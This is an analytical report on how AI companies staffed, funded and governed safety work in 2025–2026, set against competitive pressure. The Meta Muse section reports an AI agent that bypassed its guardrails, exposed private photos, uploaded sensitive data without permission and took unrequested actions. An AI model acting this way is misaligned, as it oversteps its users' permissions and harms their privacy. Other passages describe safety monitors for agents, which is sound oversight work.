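Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a system card, which Google calls a model card. It had promised the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, and had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the missing model card appeared to break both promises.

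Google then published a six-page model card. Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, called its information about safety tests "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would follow with the final version of the model. The public was already using the preliminary version, though it may be fair to hold back the full report until the final release.

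Sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter and published a background document with two charges. The group argued that Google broke the spirit of the first commitment by publishing its first safety report almost a month after the launch and leaving out any mention of outside testing, and that it explicitly broke the eighth by refusing to say whether governments had taken part in the tests, even when reporters asked.

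A DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini. Google also told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release. The institute's findings therefore could not have affected the decision to launch Gemini, though they could still have led Google to change or withdraw it.

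PauseAI worded the first charge carefully. Google's promises to publish had no deadline, so on a strict reading Google could keep them by publishing late, much as loose wording protected OpenAI over its pledge of 20 percent of compute. The second charge is stronger, though Google eventually answered the question. Neither charge shows that Google skipped its own tests, but the public lost the chance to check them while the launch was news.

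In April 2025, the month after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Google and OpenAI have very different boards and finances, but both had released a model before telling people how they had tested it. This is easier to explain by the pace of releases than by the character of either company.

### A safety team that grew through the race

DeepMind has had a team working on the safety of future, much more capable systems since 2016. In August 2024 the team, now called AGI Safety and Alignment, wrote that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent so far in 2024. It had therefore nearly doubled in about 20 months. A member put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted. That estimate left out staff who worked on the safety of current products. The team probably had between 16 and 26 people when Google's executives declared their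 code red.

The safety team grew in the same period that employees described Google's ethics staff as demoralised. Google was adding researchers to study future risks while overruling people who reviewed a product about to launch.

The researchers also seem to have had enough compute. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, wrote in early 2025 that a shortage of chips was not holding back any of its projects and that it needed people far more. Leike said the opposite about OpenAI. Shah was advertising jobs at the time, so he had a reason to describe the team favorably, but he also conceded that more urgent business pushed AGI safety aside at Google at least somewhat.

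*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), the most recent self-account, describes what the team has produced in two years but gives no headcount. The team reports strengthening Google's safety framework and making it the first at any company to include a section on misalignment. It also worked with Google's security teams to build monitoring for AI agents that Google uses internally, put probes (small detectors that read a model's internal activity) into Gemini to catch misuse, and advised more than 70 outside research projects.

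Publications are a poor measure of this work. Shah and Farquhar write that most of the team's work on safeguards is unpublished, as are its latest experiments on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge between them. The framework also now extends beyond the team. In 2024 the team did much of the work on severe risks, but Shah and Farquhar now describe that work as spread across "a huge number of teams across Google". OpenAI dispersed its work after closing the original team, whereas DeepMind kept its original team, whose members can still be asked whether the dispersed work is going well.

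The safety team now works closely with the Gemini teams to get its methods into released models. It used to avoid problems that mattered mainly for the current Gemini, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for the change: today's models may resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, choices made now could shape later models, and dangerous systems may arrive soon. If they are right, the change makes safety research more useful. But researchers who work to a product's schedule may have less time for questions that take longer to answer, and nobody outside Google can see how the team divides its time.

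Three of DeepMind's safety researchers left publicly in the summer and early autumn of 2026. Alex Turner resigned in July over a Pentagon contract that he said lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. Kanchwala writes in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that Turner had spent months arguing for stricter terms. About 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the agreement.

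Josh Engels left in August for the evaluator METR. He had enjoyed working at DeepMind, but thought there was "a terrifying chance" of AI causing immense harm within five years and that researchers needed more time (The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026)). Bilal Chughtai announced his resignation in September and asked companies to slow down, be more open and coordinate with each other (DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026)).

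None of the three complained in their reported statements of too little compute or too few colleagues. Engels and Chughtai objected to the speed of the whole industry, so a larger budget for their team would probably not have kept them. If the team still had 30 to 50 members, three departures would be 6 to 10 percent of it in about three months. At that rate, annual turnover would be close to the one third that Lovely found among OpenAI's researchers.

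### New leadership and the move to global affairs

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the lab and reports to Pichai. Dean left Google after 27 years. In a message to employees published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), Pichai wrote, "We have to accelerate all this work." He also wrote that there had never been a more important time to shape the future of AGI, and gave that task to Hassabis.

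Fortune (2026) reported that staff in London were shocked and that some wondered whether Google would eventually ease Hassabis out. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), many people had seen him as a good steward of powerful AI, and some DeepMind employees thought the change further reduced the lab's independence. Hassabis wrote that he had chosen the timing and had total confidence in Kavukcuoglu. In his new job, he has more time for public questions about AGI but less control over individual launches.

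Later that month Google prepared to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team appears to be separate from Shah's. Its work includes assessing whether Gemini could help with chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT. Google said it wanted to bring its safety and responsibility teams together. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported fears inside the company that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Staff also worried about losing access, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

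Two years earlier, Google had moved its Responsible AI teams in the other direction, into DeepMind. In *Building for our AI future*, published in April 2024, Pichai explained that the move would allow them "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". That was a good reason, and it counts against the later move unless the 90 people keep the same early access to unreleased models. The team could become weaker even if nobody loses a job. A team outside DeepMind could be freer to criticise it, but a division that defends the company to governments seems unlikely to offer that freedom.

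Google's profits make it easier to protect its safety team's staffing and computing power than its time and authority. The company can hire alignment researchers and give them chips without raising money from investors, and its safety team grew while it was racing to catch up with OpenAI. But using time or authority means delaying a product, and although advertising revenue can pay for the delay, it cannot bring back users who have switched to a rival. Google may even have had more to lose than a start-up in 2023, because ChatGPT threatened the search business that earned its profits.

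Company insiders also decide how long Google waits before releasing a model. A DeepMind forum called Launch Review approves new models, according to Google's responsible AI report (2026). A separate council on AGI consists of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. Google could show how much authority its reviewers have by publishing how often the forum has delayed a model. Kolter disclosed this information about OpenAI's safety committee in court.

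## Microsoft, Meta and xAI: closed ethics teams and a company with little safety staff

Like Google, Microsoft could pay for safety staff out of its other profits. It still closed a team that looked for ethical problems in its AI products in March 2023, just as it was adding OpenAI's models to those products. Meta broke up a similar team that November. Elon Musk's company xAI had hardly any safety staff.

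### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI writes the company's principles and rules for AI. The ethics and society team showed designers how to apply them to particular products. It invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

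In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting where John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the decision. He said much of the team had to move because the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were putting heavy pressure on staff to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused because "the pressures remain the same".

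This is the most direct statement by a manager at any of the companies that pressure to move fast caused a cut. Leike and Kokotajlo inferred OpenAI's priorities from what happened to their teams, whereas Montgomery was carrying out the cut himself. He was speaking privately to the people affected, so he had no obvious reason to make Microsoft look worse than it was. He may have found it easier to blame his superiors than to defend the decision, but he is unlikely to have made up the pressure.

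The October cut came before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Microsoft was not reacting to the chatbot's success. It had early access to OpenAI's technology and saw a chance to take customers from Google. When it relaunched its Bing search engine with AI, it told investors that every percentage point of the search market it gained would bring in $2 billion a year. Google later hurried Bard because it feared losing that market, but the competition explanation also applies to a company like Microsoft, which was not under threat and hurried because it hoped to gain market share.

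At the same meeting, Montgomery told staff that the team was "evolving" and not going away, because more of the work would happen inside product teams. The remaining staff found they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, he told them on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company. Montgomery's explanation fits the employees who moved in October, if they kept doing ethics work in their new jobs, but not the seven or so people still on the team in March.

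Microsoft replied that its overall investment in responsible AI was growing. It said it had increased the number of people doing this work in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI over the previous six years, but the statement quoted by Platformer includes no headcount. Staffing could have risen over the six years as a whole and still fallen in the last one. Three groups at Microsoft still worked on the risks of AI after the closure.

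The team's work on Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI model to generate images from text, gives an idea of how much authority the team had. In a 2022 memo, its researchers warned that anyone who typed an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could get images almost indistinguishable from that artist's own work. They suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for the work of any artist whose name people searched for. Employees say Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, which could also be true if it chose other remedies.

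These harms came from products already on sale or about to be, and they affected artists and Microsoft's reputation. Microsoft's team needed designers who would listen, but it needed few chips, unlike OpenAI's Superalignment team. Its closure is therefore very weak evidence of how much Microsoft spent on preventing catastrophes. The two companies are more comparable in motive, since people at both described launches taking priority over a team whose work might slow them down.

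### Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, also before ChatGPT's release. The team was set up in 2018 and had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists. Meta said it would reassign most of them but did not guarantee everyone a job, according to Fortune's *Meta axes responsible innovation team* (2022).

A separate Responsible AI team lasted another 14 months. Meta had formed it in 2019 to find problems in the company's approach to AI, such as training data that lacked diversity, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*. The team also worked on algorithmic bias, an issue in Meta's settlement with the US Department of Justice over discriminatory housing advertisements (Maginative's *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team*).

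In November 2023 a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company had disbanded its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the Generative AI division, which Meta had set up that February to build products, and others moved to AI infrastructure (Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023)). Meta said it wanted them closer to "core product development" (Computing's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team*). Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill promised that the company would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development" and that the former members would keep supporting that work across Meta (IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*).

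Microsoft said something similar in October 2022. An engineer on a chatbot team can notice a biased answer before release, but, as at OpenAI, the engineer's new managers decide how much time that work gets.

Meta had also laid off some of the team's members earlier in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. In November it moved the remaining members to other teams without losing anyone. Microsoft had taken the same two steps in the opposite order.

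Both of Meta's teams dealt mainly with the effects of existing products, so they were much more like Microsoft's team and Google's Ethical AI team than like Superalignment. Meta had not publicly promised either team a share of its compute, so closing them broke no public pledge of that kind. The closures are evidence about who reviews Meta's products, but they don't show how well the company prepares for more dangerous models.

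### The delay of Muse

In 2026 Meta allowed more time for safety work on Muse, an AI agent that can use a person's email, calendar, payments and health apps and keeps working when the person is not using it. Meta put off its release in April to make it more secure and launched it in the United States on 8 September. Vishal Shah, the vice president in charge of AI products, said the extra work had allowed Muse to "hit the minimum bar" for public release, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). One protection is a second agent that monitors Muse's planned actions and sometimes makes it ask for permission.

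A week later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay to argue against an agreed slowdown. Amodei had just called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman had supported him. Zuckerberg wrote on X that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to focus on safety and security, adding, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." ETV Bharat's Telugu article *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces the post in English.

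He argued that companies already have good reasons to be careful, because people won't use an agent that doesn't do what they ask, and a company whose model causes harm may have to pay for the damage. He expected alignment and trust to become what distinguishes companies' agents from one another, so any company that neglected those qualities would fall behind.

The delay partly supports him. Meta expected to spend more than $130 billion on chips and other infrastructure in 2026 and wanted new sources of revenue, yet it waited about five months without asking its rivals to do the same. That does not fit a simple version of the competition explanation. But Meta was fixing the sort of fault that customers notice. A customer whose agent sends a private file to a stranger will probably cancel the subscription, but would not complain if the agent competently helped them break into a company's computers.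 The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to prevent some harm to other people, but no company could pay for thousands of deaths.

The product still had serious faults after the extra months. In the week of the launch, Meta employees reported that an agent asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party had bypassed its guardrails and exposed someone's private photos. Others said Muse had uploaded sensitive information without permission, according to NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*. Shah had said it was impossible to promise there would never be a mistake. In November, after Muse had taken actions nobody asked for, employees worried that it might be mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data (Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026)). Muse may well have been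 worse in April, but Meta's minimum standard was evidently too low to prevent these problems.

### xAI's two or three safety staff

Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying it would be a safer alternative to OpenAI. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought it in early 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI and then SpaceXSI, according to the Russian article *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence. Разработчиков Grok переименовали* (2026). Its chatbot is called Grok.

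For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, two sources told The Washington Post. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that the team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as customers using Grok to build cyberweapons. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's detailed request for comment.

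xAI's team is more comparable to OpenAI's than Microsoft's or Meta's were because its job included severe risks, although its work was closer to OpenAI's dangerous-capability evaluation than to Superalignment's research. Two or three people could not have studied many of the ways to misuse a chatbot in depth. xAI was younger than its rivals and probably needed fewer staff overall, but having fewer employees does not reduce the number of ways its chatbot can be misused.

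In July 2025 xAI released its most advanced model, Grok 4, without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI and director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results at the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch he was concerned when companies did not follow standard practices such as publishing these results, and said governments and the public deserved to know how companies were handling the risks.

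If Hendrycks was right, xAI did at least some of the testing but failed to disclose it. Google and OpenAI had also each released a model without a system card that spring. Norman Mu, who led xAI's safety team, later wrote in a farewell post that the team had produced the company's first risk management framework and its first model cards.

Musk has never seemed very interested in such documents. At the trial of his lawsuit in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked what he knew about the company's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, and he replied, "Why would it be a card?" He may just have been mocking the term. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that he also testified that people building AGI should not need to make money from it, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company.

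### The image scandal and the departures of early 2026

From the spring of 2025, Musk spent much more time at xAI and pressed staff to make Grok more popular. He promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot. The company also relaxed its rules on sexual material. Safety staff at X, Musk's social network, repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact, according to Siddiqui and colleagues.

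In early December, three of the senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced they were leaving. The same month, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them. The nonprofit Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days from 29 December, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors.

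Grok's average daily downloads between 1 and 19 January were 72 percent higher than in the same part of December. This counts against Zuckerberg's argument that customers will punish an unsafe product. Most of the people harmed had not asked for the images, so they had no subscription to cancel, and the publicity may have attracted users. Pressure came instead from government investigations in California, Britain and the European Union.

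xAI then advertised for more safety staff. Yet a few days after The Washington Post reported this, two former employees gave The Verge a much bleaker account. One of them, who had left earlier in 2026, said the company had let its safety team go and that little review remained beyond basic filters for things such as child abuse images. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk was trying to make the model more unhinged because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. In Field (2026), in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, the reporter also noted that the new organisation chart Musk had shared did not mention a safety team.

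The chart is weak evidence because it showed four product areas and probably omitted legal staff as well. The two accounts of staffing could also both be true if xAI had lost its old team and was looking for a new one. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led both research and safety, left the same week, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Both of The Verge's sources were anonymous, and neither said how many safety staff had left.

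If the whole team did leave, xAI lost all of its dedicated safety staff, but fewer people than Microsoft dismissed on a single video call. Measured as a percentage, this would look like the worst cut at any of the companies. The larger failure was that xAI had trained and sold a leading model for most of a year with a safety team of only a few people, which would have been a problem even if nobody had resigned.

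Musk answered on X that "everyone's job is safety". According to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, he said that Tesla and SpaceX made the safest cars and rockets in the world without large, separate safety departments, and that such departments were often "fake" and existed to reassure outsiders. He described some of the departures as part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution" (The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*).

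Musk's point about fake departments has some force. Microsoft's ethics team correctly predicted the trouble with artists, and its members say the company launched the product without the remedies they had proposed. But a department's weakness is a reason to give it more authority, and he offered no evidence that xAI's engineers did the work instead. Cars and rockets also have to satisfy outside regulators, who can order a recall or refuse a launch licence. Even if safety is everyone's job, someone with a warning needs to know whom to tell, and X's safety staff found that hard to work out.

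### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position, sued the company and SpaceX in June 2026. He says Ba, his supervisor, dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to xAI's leaders on AI safety. He also claims that Musk expected the company to test its models properly, but that Ba ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim asked for. Neither company immediately commented, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

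In October, Kim told the New York City Council that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He said his boss had replied that safety work was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. Kang (2026) reported in *xAI Safety* that a SpaceX representative at the hearing said she did not know about his dismissal.

No court has yet tested Kim's claims, and he is seeking damages. He also became president of the Center for AI Safety shortly before he sued, so campaigning on the subject is now his job. But Hendrycks was running the centre when he defended xAI's testing of Grok 4, which makes it an unlikely place for someone with a careless grudge against the company to work.

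Kim blames Ba for ignoring Musk, while The Verge's source blames Musk. They may have been talking about different safety measures, since a chief executive could want tests for biological weapons and still treat limits on sexual images as censorship. In both accounts, the problem came from xAI's leaders, as the governance explanation would predict.

Competition probably made xAI's shortage of safety staff worse. xAI started years after OpenAI and Google, and one source told The Verge that it was "stuck in the catch-up phase". A company in that position has more reason than most to skip work that does not improve its next model. But DeepMind's safety team grew while Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI, so being behind is not enough to explain why xAI's team had only two or three people.

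## Headcount, compute and outside ratings: what can be measured across companies

The staffing figures for xAI, DeepMind and OpenAI come from anonymous sources, a member of one of the teams and a witness in court, who each counted different things as safety work. In November 2026 OpenAI published a figure based on its own records of how its researchers spend their time.

### OpenAI's workweeks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* is mainly about how much AI agents speed up the company's research. One of its main findings is that "documented workweeks" on safety and alignment rose 77 percent from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. OpenAI attributes this to new hires and researchers who switched from other work, and says the growth picked up significantly after its response to the Hugging Face attack.

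A workweek is presumably one person's work for a week, so the figure measures people's time but not compute, which the Superalignment team lacked.

Growth of 77 percent also doesn't show whether safety received a larger share of OpenAI's research effort. That depends on how fast the rest of the research grew:

September share = January share × 1.77 ÷ (1 + growth of all research effort)

OpenAI's summary of its main findings doesn't include the growth of research as a whole. Suppose safety took up 10 percent of the effort in January.

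| Growth of all research effort | Safety's share in September | Change in the share |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12.6% | Up by about a quarter |
| 77% | 10% | None |
| 100% | 8.9% | Down by about a tenth |

The ranking gives some information about safety's share. If OpenAI had five research areas of 100 workweeks each in January, and safety added 77 while every other area added fewer, then the total of 500 grew by less than 385, or 77 percent, and safety's share rose. The same is true whenever safety started out no larger than the average area.

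If safety started out larger than the average area, its share could have fallen. For example, if it had 200 workweeks in January, it would have added 154. If four other areas had started with 100 each and added 150 each, safety's share would have dropped from 33 to 26 percent. But research as a whole would have had to more than double in eight months, which is very fast even for OpenAI, so a rising share seems more likely. However, OpenAI decides how to divide research into areas. If it lists several kinds of capability research separately but groups all safety work together, safety is more likely to be larger than average and to come first in the ranking.

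According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, OpenAI also reorganised during those eight months. In July it merged safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. If the company then began to record work that its safety staff had already been doing, the count would have risen without anyone doing more. OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason, and the merger may not have affected the count.

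Coding agents have also changed how much work a week of a researcher's time represents. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. In separate questions, OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's headcount or compute they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of headcount and 30 percent of compute. If the heaviest users mostly work on capabilities, a count of human workweeks overstates safety's share of the research.

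### Headcounts that count different people

No other company's figures are directly comparable with OpenAI's workweeks. The available headcounts come from different years and include very different jobs.

| Company | Count | Date | Who gave it | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 30, falling to 16 | 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, after he left | Staff working on the safety of AGI |
| OpenAI | About 200 | May 2026 | Zico Kolter, in court | All safety staff, including those who write model policy and investigate misuse |
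| Google DeepMind | 30 to 50 | August 2024 | A team member | Staff working on future systems, not current products |
| Google DeepMind | About 90 | August 2026 | Press reports | A responsibility team whose work includes testing for weapons risks |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | Most of 2025 | Two anonymous sources | Staff responsible for preventing major harms |
| Anthropic | About 150, then more than 100 | April and November 2026 | The company | Staff transferred to security, safety and related work, not the total |

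The gap between xAI and OpenAI is much too large for differing definitions to explain. Even if only a fifth of Kolter's 200 people did the kind of work xAI's team did, OpenAI would have had 40, more than ten times as many. Rough figures are therefore enough to show some differences between companies, but usually not a change within one company from one year to the next, as with Kokotajlo's and Kolter's counts.

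Estimating safety staff as a share of research staff is even harder, because it requires two counts made on the same date and by the same rule. Some of the people in Kolter's figure may not be researchers. If so, dividing 200 by the number of researchers at OpenAI would overstate the share, and only the company could work out by how much.

Outsiders can't always confirm that a team exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI moved some of the members and kept a smaller team under the same name. A company could quickly settle such a dispute if it published its safety headcount by team every quarter.

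### Papers and departures

Outsiders can count a company's safety papers without its permission. But a paper appears months after the work behind it, so the count is slow to show a cut in resources. OpenAI published the weak-to-strong study in December 2023, when the team that wrote it was already struggling for compute.

The number of papers also depends on what a company lets its researchers publish, and DeepMind and OpenAI both restrict publication. A company that keeps its best safety work secret would look worse than one that publishes many minor results. At OpenAI, agents now complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the number of papers could rise even if the number of researchers doesn't.

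EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an unsigned wiki page and so a weak source, reports that 16 companies scored an average of 53 percent on their voluntary safety commitments. They averaged 71 percent on sharing safety research but only 17 percent on securing their models' weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Weights are these companies' most valuable files, so the 11 probably do protect them but don't publish the details. If so, these scores also partly measure what outsiders can see.

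Retention has the same problem, because the public mostly hears about people who leave with a statement. Garrison Lovely avoided this in his count of OpenAI authors by following everyone on a fixed list, but the list covered researchers in general, so his count gives only a rough baseline for safety staff. The three known departures from DeepMind in 2026, by contrast, are only the ones that were reported in the news.

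Counting public departures also favours companies that silence their former staff, as OpenAI did until May 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, arguing that this undermines a reasonable whistleblowing policy. Meta has had fewer public resignations over safety than OpenAI or Anthropic, but that may be because its employees risk more by speaking.

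Moves between companies are easier to follow, but a few well-known examples, such as Leike, Schulman and Josh Engels, don't show how many others moved in each direction.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies on safety since 2024. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected public documents up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that each expert could weight as they saw fit. The institute then averaged their grades. Grades use the American university scale, on which an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The table shows the overall results and those for four of the six areas.

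| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | F | D- | D |
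| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

Microsoft is not among the nine. The top three companies are well ahead of the rest, which fits what is known about their staff. Anthropic leads the three largely because of governance and information sharing. In risk assessment, the area closest to dangerous-capability evaluation, all three received a C+, though the institute put OpenAI slightly ahead. The index is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic puts more resources into safety research than OpenAI does.

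Like the commitment scores, the index rewards openness, since ten of its 37 indicators are about information sharing. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and took the last four places. Companies that do little for safety may have less reason to reply, but a company that did a lot and kept quiet would also have scored badly. The experts found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. Former employees had said much the same, so the company's silence is unlikely to fully explain that finding. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, which users can download and modify.

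The grades are less useful for following a company over time. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in the summer of 2026, but its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If one of the seven experts had graded it a step higher throughout, it would have kept its C+. Rankings can exaggerate changes too. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth, but they were among four companies with a D in the winter edition.

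Over a longer period, the grades rise. In 2024 Anthropic received a C and the other five companies a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Mreža's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki* describes a later edition, apparently that of summer 2025, in which OpenAI received a C. Yet in the same period OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, and its testers complained that they had days instead of months for testing. Its grade therefore did not track the resources of its safety teams, though the company may have improved in other ways or the experts may have changed their standards.

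The institute is not a neutral rater. The news section of the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* lists a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation that the institute launched early in 2026. Its president, Max Tegmark, had already blamed a "race to the bottom" between unregulated companies in a Los Angeles Times article reposted by Magzter. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the advocacy group that criticised OpenAI's terms for outside assessors. These interests give the institute a reason to grade harshly, but they don't explain as well why it placed some companies so far above others. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether the experts agreed.

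The written findings are more informative than the grades about who holds authority. The experts recommend that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and they find it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement. They also conclude that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with that finding. Anyone can check the change by comparing old and new documents, which makes it the best-supported trend across companies. But it only concerns what companies promise, and they could have hired more safety staff in the same years.

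The index used evidence only up to 3 June, so it left out the attack on Hugging Face and everything OpenAI and Anthropic spent in response. Much of the growth in OpenAI's safety workweeks came after that date.

### Compute, monitoring and outside checks

Compute is even harder to compare than headcount, because the only information available is an estimate by insiders for the Superalignment team and a statement that DeepMind's team had enough.

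Monitoring will make safety's share of compute even harder to interpret. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Suppose a company uses 2 of its 100 units of compute for alignment research and starts monitoring half of the rest at that rate. Monitoring takes 9.8 extra units, so the company can truthfully report that safety's share of its compute has risen from 2 percent to nearly 11, even though alignment research still gets 2 units and its share has fallen slightly. Monitoring may well be the better use of the compute, but anyone assessing whether the company is closer to controlling much more capable systems would need separate figures for monitoring and alignment research.

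Companies choose what to include in such figures, and none publishes audited ones. The four assessments OpenAI announced in November cover its models, safeguards and monitoring, but their stated subjects do not include staffing or budgets.

However, an outside body could examine them. METR has used Anthropic's internal data to study how much AI speeds up research at the company. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and METR said that some findings behind its conclusions on risk were also missing from the public version. Even so, the public learned far more than it could have from a company's press release.

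METR's estimate also makes growth in safety work harder to interpret. If a company's models improve twice as fast, its safety staff have half as long to study each advance. A team that grew by 77 percent would then have slightly less total staff time for each advance than before, even if its share of the company's research had risen.

OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to report publicly how much AI is speeding up their own research. Lawmakers who agree could require the same report to include workweeks and compute for each research area. Every company would use the same definition of safety and list monitoring separately. Two or three years of these reports would show whether safety's share of workweeks and compute was falling at every company or only at some.

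## Competition, governance or reorganisation: what the cases show together

Until companies publish such reports, anyone testing the three explanations has to work from individual cases. The explanations make different predictions about when companies lose safety resources, which companies lose them and where the staff go.

### What each explanation predicts

If competition lowers safety investment, we would expect several companies to lose safety resources soon after an event that increases competition for all of them. We would also expect managers to mention rivals when they explain a cut, and companies with very different owners and boards to reduce safety investment too, since they all face the same pressure.

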